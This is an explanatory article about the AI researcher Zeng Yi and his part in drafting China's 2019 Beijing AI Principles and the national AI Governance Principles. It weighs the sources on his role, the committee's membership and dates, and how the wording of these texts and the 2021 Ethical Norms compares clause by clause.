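# Zeng Yi, China's national AI governance committee and the Beijing AI Principles

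## The committee, the Beijing academy and Zeng Yi's posts in 2019

Zeng Yi (曾毅), who publishes in English as Yi Zeng, is an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. In the spring of 2019 he was involved in two Chinese statements of AI ethics principles. He led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute then six months old, released on 25 May. An expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) released the national Governance Principles on 17 June, and Zeng held one of the committee's seven seats. He is not the younger AI safety researcher of the same name who has worked in the United States.

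Zeng was attached to both texts and only 23 days separate them, so the national text could easily be taken for a reworking of the Beijing one. Whether it was depends partly on the wording, but also on what sort of bodies the committee and the Beijing academy were and whether anyone besides Zeng belonged to both.

Zeng works in a technical field, brain-inspired AI, which uses findings about how brains work to design AI systems. An undated biographical note from Tsinghua University lists him as professor and deputy director at the Research Center for Brain-inspired Intelligence, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. It also lists two posts in AI governance, his seat on the committee and the directorship of BAAI's Research Center on AI Ethics and Governance. He has remained based at the Institute of Automation, and by April 2025, according to SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025),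 he was also dean of a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance.

*Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, quoted him as "BAAI director Zeng Yi". Readers could take this to mean that Zeng ran the whole academy, but he directed one research centre inside it, and Xinhua's reporter probably shortened that title. Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, became BAAI's first dean when it opened, according to Deng's *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (2018). Huang still held the post in spring 2019, when the Chinese news site Huanqiu covered a BAAI press event at which he spoke as dean and Tang Jie as deputy dean. By October the academy also had a chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, who presided over the opening of its annual conference, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕* (2019).

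### The committee

The committee grew out of the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued on 20 July 2017. According to Yang's lecture slides, *Ethical A.I. in China*, the plan already envisaged an AI governance committee. MOST took charge of carrying out the plan. At a kick-off meeting on 15 November 2017, the ministry launched a Promotion Office, with representatives of 15 ministries and commissions, and a separate Strategic Advisory Committee of 27 people. Murphy's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* lists the 27. Seventeen were members of China's national academies of sciences and engineering, and five came from industry. Xue Lan, a public policy specialist at Tsinghua University with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, was one of two members listed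 only as professors.

Xue was therefore already advising on the plan when he became chair of the new governance committee. Yang dates his appointment to 15 February 2019. Murphy writes that the Promotion Office held its 2019 work conference on the same day, with the whole Strategic Advisory Committee present. The appointment may well have been made at that conference, though neither Yang nor Murphy says so.

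On 11 March the science minister, Wang Zhigang, told reporters that AI development was "ahead of moral and legal progression" in China and elsewhere (Xia 2019, *Tech minister*). The committee first met on 26 March.

The appointment and the meeting probably explain why the sources disagree about when the committee began. Liu (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, puts its creation in February. Wang said March, in a speech that Xinhua's *China Focus* (2019) covered.

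The list of members in New America's *Translation* (2019), an English version of the Governance Principles from a think tank in Washington, runs as follows:

- Xue Lan, Tsinghua University (chair)
- Li Renhan, Shanghai University
- Huang Tiejun, Peking University
- Gao Qiqi, East China University of Political Science and Law
- Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Zhou Bowen, JD.com, an e-commerce company
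- Yin Qi, Megvii, a computer-vision company

Yang's slides list the same seven names but place Li Renhan at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and connect Li's work on AI standards with a law centre there. Li may have had ties to both universities. Yang also says two others attended the first meeting, MOST vice-minister Li Meng and the investor Kai-Fu Lee. New America treats Lee as an outside contributor who reportedly sent written recommendations, so his presence did not make him a member.

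English sources use two names for the committee. New America translates it as the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee. The official English text, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), uses the name National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence.

The committee was a panel of seven people with full-time jobs elsewhere, although Liu's description of it as "the AI branch of the Chinese government" makes it sound like a department. According to New America's summary, Xue said its task was to research policy recommendations for AI governance and find areas for international cooperation. Zhang (2019), in *New principles in place for future AI growth*, adds that it was to examine the effects of AI on law, ethics and society. It could also draft and publish a text under its own name, with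 the ministry's help. On the day the Governance Principles came out, a MOST planning official, Zhang Xu, explained how online suggestions, expert reviews and consultations had contributed to them, according to a report in Technology Times.

The committee could not make law, fine a company or order a product off the market. In China, the National People's Congress makes laws, and the State Council and its ministries issue binding regulations. The Governance Principles set out what "various parties related to AI development" should do. They call for an accountability mechanism but do not create one or name an agency to check compliance.

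Texts like this are soft law, meaning published rules with no penalties for breaking them. Soft law can still change behaviour. A year after publication, Dou (2020), in *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*, reported Xue's view that more AI companies had issued internal policies based on the principles. Xue also thought companies needed to be more proactive, especially about users' privacy. As chair, he was assessing his own committee's work, and his complaint is perhaps more informative than his praise because it shows him relying on persuasion.

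The Beijing AI Principles had even less official weight. TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, noted at the time that the State Council had neither written nor endorsed them. Both texts were soft law, but only the Governance Principles came from a body that a national ministry had set up for the purpose.

### The Beijing academy

BAAI opened on 14 November 2018, with Wang Zhigang and Beijing's mayor, Chen Jining, attending. Deng says the academy is directed and supported by the city government and by Haidian, the district that contains Peking and Tsinghua universities. It was the third such institute the city had founded, after one for brain research and one for quantum information. Its founding was part of a city action plan for AI, which China Daily's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018) says was guided by MOST and the municipal government.

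The funding for BAAI mentioned in Huanqiu's spring report was local, although accounts in English often describe the institute as backed by MOST. Beijing's science and technology commission had provided 340 million yuan (roughly 50 million US dollars) for 2018 and 2019, and Haidian supplied office space and help with recruiting. Zhang Guanglian, a deputy director of the commission, said at the same event that the city would next seek support from MOST and other national bodies so that BAAI could take on major national AI projects. In early 2019, the ministry's backing seems to have consisted mostly of guidance and approval. TechNode supposed that MOST "very likely" cleared the Beijing AI Principles for publication. That is a reasonable guess about how Chinese institutions work, but TechNode offers no evidence.

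The academy drew its participants from the city's universities and technology companies. Huanqiu names Peking University, Tsinghua University, Baidu, Xiaomi, ByteDance, Megvii and Meituan. The signatories of the Beijing AI Principles were a different though overlapping group. According to *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, a page on the website of an ethics centre that Zeng leads, those endorsing the text on the day of release included:

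- Peking University
- Tsinghua University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (Zeng's employer)
- the Institute of Computing Technology of the same academy
- the Artificial Intelligence Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance, an industry league

TechNode lists Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among the endorsers. Xinhua says more carefully that the league, which involved firms like those three, signed. Belonging to a league that endorsed a text is weaker evidence of a company's commitment than signing the text itself.

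Zeng was not the only link between the academy and the committee. Huang Tiejun, who outranked Zeng at BAAI, was its dean before the committee existed and sat on the committee from its first meeting. If ideas passed from the academy to the committee through a shared member, Huang was at least as well placed as Zeng to carry them. Huang's rank does not show that he wrote any part of either text, but because he also belonged to both bodies, Zeng's double membership alone cannot establish that ideas passed through him.

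Yin Qi was connected to the academy through his company, Megvii. It was one of BAAI's participating firms, and in the spring of 2019 it became the academy's first partner in a joint laboratory, which worked on image recognition. At the launch the partners released Objects365, a collection of more than 600,000 images for training software to recognise everyday objects. The collaboration was technical and had no evident bearing on ethics, so it shows little more than that a second committee member had dealings with the academy.

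The committee and the academy were also linked, more loosely, through the members' employers. Xue's university, Tsinghua, took part in BAAI and signed its principles. Four of the seven committee members (Xue, Huang, Zeng and Yin) came from institutions that belonged to the academy, signed its text or did both. The employers of Li, Gao and Zhou are not named above, but the published lists only give examples and may leave others out. Few people and institutions worked on AI governance in China in 2019, so some overlap of this kind was likely whatever Zeng did.

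### February to June 2019

Sources also differ on when BAAI released its principles. New America and TechNode both give 28 May, as does a journal's reprint of the text, *Beijing AI Principles* (2019). The reprint opens with practically the same sentence as TechNode's article, so those two should not count as independent sources. The evidence for 25 May is stronger. Xinhua had already reported the release on Sunday 26 May, saying it took place on Saturday, and the website of Zeng's centre also gives 25 May.

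The later date most likely comes from the academy's own site. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020), which Huang Tiejun co-wrote, cites the BAAI web page with an update date of 28 May 2019. It appears that BAAI and its partners unveiled the text on the Saturday, and that the following Tuesday the academy put it online, where foreign readers found it.

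| Date in 2019 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | Xue Lan becomes chair of the committee | Yang |
| 11 March | The science minister warns that AI is outpacing morals and law | Xia |
| 26 March | The committee holds its first meeting | Yang |
| 16 May | The minister announces that the committee is drafting a governance code | Xinhua |
| 25 May | BAAI and its partners release the Beijing AI Principles | Xinhua |
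| 28 May | BAAI's web page carries the text | Wu and colleagues |
| 31 May | An industry alliance publishes a draft pledge on self-discipline | New America |
| 17 June | The committee releases the Governance Principles | New America |

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which was behind the pledge of 31 May, had a different sponsor from the similarly named league that endorsed the Beijing AI Principles. According to New America's *Translation* of the pledge, a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the group that launched the alliance in October 2017. The pledge was open for comment until 30 June, so it was still a draft when the committee published. Three Chinese bodies with different sponsors were therefore writing about AI ethics in the same few weeks. Outside China, the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, had issued its own AI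 principles on 22 May.

The 16 May entry is the most relevant to Zeng's influence. Wang Zhigang told a conference in Tianjin that day that the committee was already drafting its text and would publish it soon. The committee had begun drafting at least nine days before the Beijing AI Principles became public, so the order of publication is weak evidence of which text influenced the other. Borrowing remains possible in either direction, since Zeng and Huang could have taken an unpublished Beijing draft into the committee's discussions or brought the committee's ideas back to the academy.

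## What is known of Zeng Yi's part in the drafting

Most of the evidence on who wrote these principles is single sentences in biographies, official notices and news reports, and many of those sentences come from Zeng or institutions he leads. They concern the two texts from 2019 and the Ethical Norms, a longer code that the committee issued on 25 September 2021. A paper from December 2018 also shows what Zeng thought about AI principles before the committee existed.

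### Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles

*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) collected 27 lists of AI principles published in several countries by late 2018 and compared what they covered. Thirteen came from universities, professional societies and other non-governmental groups, and ten from industry, including Google, Microsoft and Sony. Four came from public bodies: two from Japan's communications ministry, one from Britain's House of Lords and one from a European ethics advisory group. None came from the Chinese government. The only list with a Chinese web address was the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles (2018), and that address belonged to the authors' own institute.

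The three researchers chose ten topics by hand and gave each a list of keywords. The keywords for fairness, for example, were fairness, justice, bias, discrimination and prejudice. The other topics included humanity, collaboration, sharing, transparency, privacy, security, safety and accountability. The tenth covered artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, meaning future systems that would match or far exceed people across most mental tasks.

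Two documents can express the same idea in different words, so the researchers expanded each keyword list with word2vec, a method that represents each word as a vector of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The researchers measured the closeness of a keyword with vector k and another word with vector w by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, (k · w) / (|k| |w|), which approaches 1 as the directions converge. They ranked candidate words by this number, read down the ranking until they reached a word that plainly meant something else, and cut the list there.

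A document's "topic coverage" was the share of the ten topics that it mentioned, and a single keyword appearing once counted as a mention. The Harmonious principles mentioned eight topics, which gave them 80 per cent coverage and joint seventh place. They came only sixteenth by number of keywords, because they went into little detail. The software company SAP came tenth by keywords but joint fourteenth by topics, as it had apparently left out sharing, accountability and AGI.

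This is a crude measure, since a firm commitment to privacy and a passing mention of it score the same. Zeng and colleagues note a related problem with the word "race", which refers to an arms race in one document and to discrimination in another. They also caution that a low score may reflect a choice of emphasis. Their comparison between types of author is weaker still, with only four government documents. They found that companies wrote more about collaboration and less about privacy and security, and that governments wrote significantly less about accountability than academic bodies did.

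Zeng and colleagues argued for linking the lists because each contained something the others lacked, a reason that does not depend much on the rankings. The Montreal Declaration, for example, extended concern to every creature able to feel, while IBM's principles were based on the view that AI would not realistically become conscious. Adopting any one list would lose what was distinctive in the others, so the researchers proposed a larger framework in which the lists could "interact and complement each other". They built a website where users could search the collection by keyword or for paragraphs with similar meanings.

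The paper's abstract states that no list is complete, but its results section states that "one of the principle proposals covered all the major topics". "One" may be a misprint for "none". Even if it is not, the case for linking holds, because a list can mention all ten topics but treat most of them thinly.

Zeng and colleagues ended by recommending that companies and academics take safety more seriously. They also recommended that people writing principles plan for AGI and superintelligence, which most of the 27 lists left out, and move from "human-centered" to "harmonious" design, which would mean considering humans and future AI together as "cognitive living systems".

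MOST was already supporting this work. The paper's acknowledgement lists an AI development research centre under the ministry as a funder, and BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, a list of Zeng's posts, records him as an invited expert at apparently the same centre from 2018. The ministry therefore knew something of his work on principles before it formed the committee. That may be why he got a seat, though no source gives the reason.

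### The Beijing AI Principles

Zeng's role is clearest for the Beijing text. According to *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, the page on his centre's website, he was "lead drafter" and led the development of the principles, while BAAI led their release. His centre has an interest in giving him the credit, but the press coverage is consistent with its account. Zeng was the only person Xinhua quoted on the weekend of the release, and he told the agency that the principles "reflect our position, vision and our willingness to create a dialogue" with other countries.

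Later accounts agree that Zeng led the drafting but differ on whether he did so alone. In *Yi Zeng*, an interview for the journal National Science Review, Hepeng Jia (2020) writes that he "jointly led" it. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge writes in a profile that he led "the effort on drafting and grounding". None of these sources names a co-drafter. Six institutions released the text together, so other people surely commented on it, and Zeng's two co-authors from 2018 would have been natural helpers, but nothing documents their involvement.

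### The Governance Principles

Descriptions of Zeng's role in drafting the national text range from joint leadership to mere involvement. Jia says in a single sentence that he "jointly led the drafting" of both 2019 texts. The Leverhulme Centre and the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, an American non-profit, call him "one of the main drafters". His own centre claims the least, writing in an entry on its website that he "is involved to produce the Chinese and English versions" as a member of the committee. The entry is part of the *Translation Series on AI Ethics, Governance and Sustainable Development*, which Zeng edits with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge.

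| Source | Beijing AI Principles | Governance Principles |
|---|---|---|
| *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* | "lead drafter" | No mention |
| Jia | "jointly led the drafting" | "jointly led the drafting" |
| Leverhulme Centre and Carnegie Council | "leads the effort on drafting" | "one of the main drafters" |
| Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh | Six institutions as joint issuers, no drafter | "involved to produce the Chinese and English versions" |
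| BrainCog | No mention | Committee membership only |

These five sources are not all independent. The Leverhulme and Carnegie profiles contain nearly the same sentences, so both probably reproduce a biography that Zeng or his office supplied. Jia may have drawn the introduction from similar material, as interviewers often do. If so, the stronger claims all come from Zeng himself, who was in a position to know but was also describing his own achievements.

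His centre's wording is ambiguous. "Involved" could describe someone who had only helped with the translation. But the entry also mentions the Chinese version, and since the committee's original was in Chinese, helping to produce it could well mean helping to write it. The centre does not say in the entry that he led the work. It called him lead drafter of the Beijing text, so it would probably have said something similar here if he had held the same position.

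MOST's notice accompanying the Chinese text, *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), describes the same online suggestions, expert reviews and consultations that the ministry official Zhang Xu described on the day of release. It also describes drafting the principles as the committee's key task for the year. The text ends with the committee's name and the date, and names no individual drafter. Neither the notice nor New America gives the contents of the public's suggestions or of Kai-Fu Lee's reported written advice, or says whether the committee accepted any of it.

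This account is compatible with Zeng having been a main drafter. A committee can take advice from hundreds of people and still leave the writing to two or three members. Official notices also tend to present such texts as the product of consensus, so the absence of his name is weak evidence that he was not a main drafter. It seems likely that he was one of several people who wrote the Governance Principles. It is less certain that he led the work, even jointly, and no source attributes a particular clause to him.

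### The UN goals in the English version

One difference between the Chinese and English versions looks at first like a sign of Zeng's involvement. The aims in the Chinese preamble include 推动经济、社会及生态可持续发展, roughly "to promote sustainable economic, social and ecological development". New America's independent translation stays close to this. The official English version, which China Daily carried on the day of release and the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences, reposted, instead has "support the economic, social, and environmental pillars of the UN sustainable development goals". The Chinese text does not mention these 17 goals for 2030, which UN members adopted in 2015.

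Sixteen months later Zeng told Jia that, compared with other AI principles, the national text "particularly emphasizes" using AI to support the "economic, social and environmental pillars" of the same UN goals. He has chaired a network on AI and the goals since 2020, according to BrainCog. His centre credits him with work on the English version, so it is reasonable to suspect that he put the phrase in.

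There are several reasons to treat that suspicion with caution. The interview follows the English version in other places too. Zeng explains agile governance, the eighth principle, as including the need to "engage with multi-stakeholders", which is in the official English but has no counterpart in the Chinese. He or an editor may have had the English text in front of them, and if so, his repeating the phrase about the UN goals would be weak evidence of who first wrote it.

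His earlier work does not show the same interest. The Beijing AI Principles, which he did lead, call for "the sustainable development of nature and society" without mentioning the UN, and sustainability was not among the ten topics in the 2018 paper. Later evidence also fits the theory poorly. The committee used the same Chinese phrase in the Ethical Norms in 2021, and the English translation from Zeng's centre has "promote the sustainable development of economy, society and ecology". It does not mention the UN goals, though it was an obvious place to add them again if that had been his habit.

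The English version also differs from the Chinese in other places. The Chinese text calls for eliminating bias and discrimination, and the English for eliminating them "as much as possible". "Orderly" competition in Chinese became "fair" competition in English. The illegal collection of personal information is "strictly prohibited" in the English, where the Chinese has "oppose". Whoever prepared the English version was editing as well as translating, perhaps with foreign readers in mind. That could have been Zeng, another committee member, a ministry official or someone at China Daily. Even proof that it was Zeng would show only that he wrote the English phrase, not who wrote the Chinese text.

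### How Zeng explained the national text

When the Governance Principles came out in June 2019, Zeng was one of three committee members who spoke to the Chinese press, along with Xue Lan and Li Renhan. *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (Zhang, 2019) quotes him referring to "the principles we issued today", a phrase any member might have used. He said that many countries shared the concern about deepfakes (realistic fake footage made with AI) and that the world needed "a global collaborative mechanism" for governing AI. He counted some 40 countries and international organisations that had already published guidelines, and said China should contribute its own experience. He also thought that many AI engineers lacked the training to judge the long-term effects of their work, and that education was the key to putting the principles into practice.

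Zeng gave other outlets a more distinctive interpretation of the principles. He told Liu that many companies were developing "human-centric approaches" to AI, whereas China wanted to promote "the harmony between the human and ecology". He expected more concrete measures from Beijing and Shanghai, which MOST had picked as the first two pilot zones for AI development. In Liu's television report (2019) on the same event, he called for "strategic research to predict the future". Xinhua reported that he stressed international cooperation and research to forecast AI's long-term development. China Economic Review's *China issues AI governance principles* and Technology Times both carried versions of the Xinhua report. In the fuller version, he also described the principles as China's "initiative and commitment" to the world.

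His 2018 paper made three recommendations, two of which were to replace human-centred design with harmony and to plan for the long term. The match with his June 2019 remarks to reporters is suggestive but inexact, because the paper meant harmony between people and future AI systems, while in 2019 he meant harmony between people and the natural environment. Committee members also tend to emphasise to reporters the parts of a text they like best, whoever wrote them.

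Zeng paraphrased the national text freely in the 2020 interview, telling Jia that it treats fairness and justice as "the most critical" principle. It comes second of eight in both versions, and neither version ranks the principles. On cooperation between cultures, he cited a traditional Chinese saying, "be in Harmony, yet be different", which is similar in spirit to his earlier argument for linking different lists of principles. He again complained that engineers had little training in ethics. He also mentioned a course on the philosophy and ethics of AI that he and his colleagues had started at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences in the summer of 2018. More than 80 per cent of its students came from engineering schools.

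Zeng's account of how the two 2019 texts relate needs the most careful reading. He said that MOST had by then approved 11 pilot zones to work on local versions of AI governance principles. Beijing, as the first zone, "has been working on technical groundings" of the national text and had released the Beijing AI Principles through BAAI. This suggests that the Beijing text was a local application of the national one, although it came out first. Zeng may have been describing how national and local work were supposed to fit together by 2020, without thinking much about the dates. He does not say that the Beijing drafters had seen the committee's draft, and his remark is poor evidence that either text was based on the other.

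### The Ethical Norms

There is even less evidence of Zeng's part in the 2021 code. The official notice, MOST's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), describes research on specific themes, a period of concentrated drafting and a round of consultation, but does not name any drafters. The committee signed the code and, under article 23, is responsible for interpreting it and guiding its implementation. Zeng's entry on the BrainCog list gives his committee membership as running from 2019 with no end date, so he was presumably still a member, but the list does not mention the code. The Leverhulme and Carnegie profiles attribute drafting roles to him in both 2019 texts but not in the 2021 code, which they may predate.

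Zeng's centre translated the Norms into English. The copy of *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, links to the translation on the centre's website at an address dated 27 September 2021. That was two days after the committee issued the Norms and one day after MOST posted the Chinese text. The Norms are only a few pages long, so a competent translator could have finished them in a day without the early access that Zeng's seat on the committee could have given his staff.

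The translators made at least one addition. The Chinese text requires that AI always remain under human control, while the English version uses "meaningful human control", a term familiar from international debates about autonomous weapons. Zeng's centre was evidently willing to adjust official language for readers abroad, which makes it a little more plausible that he had done the same with the UN goals in 2019. No known source describes him contributing to the Chinese text of the Norms.

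## How far the texts overlap, clause by clause

No source ties Zeng to a particular clause of the national text, but the wording could still be evidence of his influence. If the Beijing and national texts share unusual phrases, one explanation is that some of the same people drafted both.

The three texts cover similar subjects but arrange them differently. The Beijing AI Principles sort their 15 principles by activity, with seven for research and development, three for use and five for governance. The eight Governance Principles are values or ways of working, such as fairness and open collaboration, and mostly apply to everyone involved with AI. The Ethical Norms are a code of 25 articles. Article 3 contains the six basic norms: human well-being, fairness, privacy, controllability, responsibility and ethical literacy. Articles 5 to 22 contain the 18 specific norms, with five for managing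 AI (including making policy), four for research and development, four for supply and five for use.

The 2021 Norms are therefore arranged more like the Beijing text than like the committee's own earlier principles. This resemblance is not very significant, because grouping rules by who must follow them is an obvious way to organize a code. In content, the Norms follow the 2019 Governance Principles, as the committee intended. It wrote in the preamble that one purpose of the Norms is to refine and implement (细化落实) those principles.

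### Matching the clauses

The table pairs each of the committee's 2019 national principles with the closest Beijing clauses and 2021 norms. The entries for the national principles and the norms follow the committee's Chinese originals, and the Beijing entries follow the English text in *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*.

| Governance Principles | Nearest Beijing clauses | Nearest Ethical Norms | Main point in common |
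|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony and friendliness (和谐友好) | Do Good; For Humanity; Use Wisely and Properly | Basic norm 1; Articles 19 and 20 | Human well-being and values; no misuse |
| Fairness and justice (公平公正) | Be Ethical | Basic norm 2; Article 13 | Less bias and discrimination |
| Inclusivity and sharing (包容共享) | Be Diverse and Inclusive; Open and Share; Education and Training | Basic norm 2; Article 14 | No data or platform monopolies |
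| Respect for privacy (尊重隐私) | For Humanity; Informed-consent | Basic norm 3; Article 16 | Privacy and the user's right to know |
| Security and controllability (安全可控) | Control Risks; Be Ethical | Basic norm 4; Article 12 | Transparent, traceable and auditable systems |
| Shared responsibility (共担责任) | Be Responsible; Be Ethical | Basic norm 5; Article 10 | Accountability and ethical conduct |
| Open collaboration (开放协作) | Harmony and Cooperation | Article 9 | Cooperation across disciplines, fields and regions |
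| Agile governance (敏捷治理) | Adaptation and Moderation; Subdivision and Implementation; Long-term Planning | Articles 1, 5 and 8 | Adaptable governance over the whole life cycle |

In the table, 14 of the 15 Beijing clauses have a national counterpart, and the exception is the clause on employment. This overlap is not very impressive, because the clauses match only in subject. Most AI ethics codes of the time dealt with fairness, privacy, safety and accountability, and the eight national principles are broad enough to cover nearly any list.

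Comparing the English versions can mislead because the same Chinese phrase may be translated in different ways. In the preamble to the Beijing text, the website of Zeng's centre has "a community of common destiny", while the journal reprint, *Beijing AI Principles*, has "a human community with a shared future". Both are common translations of 人类命运共同体, a slogan of Chinese diplomacy. The official English version of the Governance Principles, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) reposted, uses the second translation, so its wording matches the reprint here but not the website's copy.

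### The closest matches

The Beijing principle called Open and Share encourages open AI platforms "to avoid data/platform monopolies" and to give different regions and industries equal opportunities. The third national principle also opposes data and platform monopolies (避免数据与平台垄断), and it calls for upgrading industries and narrowing regional gaps. Sharing all three subjects makes the match stronger than sharing monopolies alone would. However, the Beijing drafters proposed open platforms as the remedy, while the committee proposed open and orderly competition. By 2021 the committee had turned its opposition to monopolies into a rule for suppliers, who under Article 14 must not use data or platform monopolies to disrupt the market.

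Both 2019 texts call for revocation mechanisms. The Beijing clause on informed consent calls for "data and service revocation mechanisms" for unexpected circumstances. The fourth national principle calls for better mechanisms for authorising and revoking the use of personal data (完善个人数据授权撤销机制). This principle does not cover services, but it is not limited to unexpected circumstances. The Norms have no revocation mechanism, but they protect people's rights to know about and consent to the use of their information, and add a separate right to leave an interaction with an AI system.

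The Beijing AI Principles call for AI systems to be more transparent, explainable and predictable, and more "traceable, auditable and accountable". Under the fifth national principle, AI systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and gradually become auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy. Article 12 of the Norms repeats that whole list and adds "understandable" (可理解性), "verifiable" (可验证) and "predictable" (可预测).

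"Predictable" was in the Beijing text but not the national one, and the committee adopted it two years later. If the committee took its new words from an earlier Chinese text at all, the industry alliance's draft pledge of 31 May 2019 is a more likely source than the Beijing text. In New America's translation, the pledge has both "predictability" and "verifiability", whereas the Beijing text has only predictability.

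All three texts cover the whole life cycle of AI, from research to everyday use. The Beijing AI Principles call for detailed guidelines and their implementation to cover it. The committee's governance principles are meant to apply throughout the life cycle (全生命周期) of AI products and services, and the stated purpose of its 2021 Norms is to build ethics into that cycle.

The two texts match most closely on future AI, where they make similar points in the same order. The Beijing principle on Long-term Planning encourages ongoing research into the potential risks of AGI, superintelligence and "Augmented Intelligence", together with strategic designs to keep AI beneficial. The eighth national principle ends by calling for continued research and forecasting on the potential risks of more advanced future AI (未来更高级人工智能), so that AI always develops in a direction beneficial to humanity.

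The two texts look even more similar in English. The official English version of the national text aims "to ensure that AI will always be beneficial for human society", and the Beijing text aims "to ensure that AI will always be beneficial to society and nature". The Chinese version of the national text is less similar because it refers to the direction of AI's development and to humanity (人类), not society. Perhaps whoever prepared the official English version had the English text of the Beijing Principles at hand. That would fit with Zeng's centre crediting him for work on that version. But the closer match in English is evidence about the translation, not about how the Chinese text was drafted.

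The committee did not repeat the passage in its 2021 Norms. Article 8 calls for monitoring, assessment and early warning of the potential risks of AI development in general, and does not mention more advanced systems.

### Where the texts differ

The Beijing text is the only one of the three to name AGI or superintelligence, and the only one to warn of a "malicious AI race", which its drafters hoped cooperation between countries and organisations would prevent. This worry was already familiar abroad. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) discusses an earlier principle that asked development teams to cooperate so that they would not cut corners on safety. The principle comes from the Asilomar list, which AI researchers and others drew up at a conference in California.

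One of the Beijing AI Principles is devoted to employment. The drafters recommended an "inclusive attitude" to AI's effects on jobs but caution about promoting applications that could have a huge impact on them. They also encouraged new forms of work that use human strengths. A separate principle on education covers psychological and emotional adjustment to AI as well as technical skills. In 2019, the committee asked for AI education and help for disadvantaged groups but did not mention jobs.

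Another phrase in the Beijing AI Principles, "Optimizing Symbiosis" (优化共生), is closely associated with Zeng. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (Zhu, 2022) traces it to the traditional Chinese philosophy of harmony and quotes an interview in which Zeng called human-centred principles "somewhat short-sighted". Zeng's reasons were that they neglect humanity's relations with nature and that future AI might become conscious or a moral agent.

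Neither committee text contains the phrase. The closest either comes is a reference, found in both, to harmony between humans and machines (人机和谐). But the Norms begin their list of basic norms with 以人为本, "people-centred", which is, at least in wording, the approach Zeng had criticised. The expression is a long-standing Communist Party slogan, so the committee may not have been taking a position on conscious machines. Still, the 2021 Norms contain at best a diluted version of Zeng's most distinctive idea.

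The committee's main additions in 2019 concern law, security and the state. The committee required developers and users to strictly obey laws and regulations, whereas the Beijing text contains a call for researchers to consider legal risks but no general duty to obey the law. The committee also made "societal security", in New America's translation, a premise of AI development. It wanted countries to work towards an international governance framework while fully respecting each country's own principles and practices, a reservation that is absent from the Beijing clause on global cooperation.

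The Beijing text is more specific about rights than the national one. It lists privacy, dignity, freedom and autonomy, while the national text refers to 人类权益 (human "rights and interests"), a looser term than 人权, the usual Chinese for human rights. The committee used 人权 in its 2021 Norms, and in Article 7 it told those who manage AI to respect privacy, freedom, dignity and safety. This brought the Norms closer to the Beijing text, though the industry alliance's pledge had also included freedom and dignity.

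The largest addition in 2021 was human control over AI systems. Under the fourth basic norm, people may refuse an AI service, and may leave an interaction with AI or stop an AI system's operation at any time. AI must always remain under human control. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "terminate" for the right to stop a system. The translation in AGORA uses "suspend", which is closer to the usual meaning of the Chinese 中止. Neither 2019 text has a comparable right, but the alliance's pledge required that humans be able to take over a system promptly.

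The Norms also cover suppliers' practical duties in more detail. Companies must tell users when a product uses AI, offer a simple way to opt out, and prepare emergency procedures and arrangements to compensate for losses. Under the sixth basic norm, on ethical literacy, people should learn about AI ethics and neither underestimate nor exaggerate the risks.

### What shared wording can show

Some of this overlap comes from ideas that were common in AI ethics in 2019. The OECD's principles of 22 May covered inclusive growth and sustainable development, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. They also included traceability and required systems to be safe throughout their life cycle. The guidelines that the European Union's expert group published in April listed traceability under transparency and auditability under accountability.

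The OECD adopted its text only three days before the Beijing release, so the Beijing drafters are unlikely to have worked from the finished version. All these groups were probably drawing on the same international discussion. Zeng certainly was, since he had collected 27 earlier lists for his 2018 paper. The shared references to traceable and auditable systems and to the life cycle are therefore poor evidence of common drafters. The Beijing clause on employment was not very unusual either, since the OECD also advised governments to prepare for changes in the labour market.

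In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne (2021) compared the eight national principles with the EU group's seven requirements. They listed the headings side by side and interpreted the wording in light of Confucian and Enlightenment thought. They found that both texts promote fairness, robustness, privacy, safety and transparency. But they thought the Chinese text mostly encouraged good practice for the benefit of society, while the European one mostly protected individuals from particular harms.

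Fung and Etienne's evidence for this contrast is mixed. They cite the aim of eliminating prejudice "as much as possible" as an example of softer Chinese constraints, but that qualification appears only in the official English version. Their other example, that transparency should improve continuously, holds in both languages. They also write that China does not approach AI governance by asking "what AI might become", which is hard to reconcile with the eighth principle's call for research on that question.

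Official phrases also account for some of the overlap. The phrase "shared future for humanity" appears in all three Chinese texts because it is state vocabulary. The third national principle is built around green, coordinated, inclusive and shared development, and three of those four terms come from a list of development concepts that the Communist Party adopted in 2015. The committee could have drawn its points about regional gaps and shared benefits from that list without seeing a Beijing draft.

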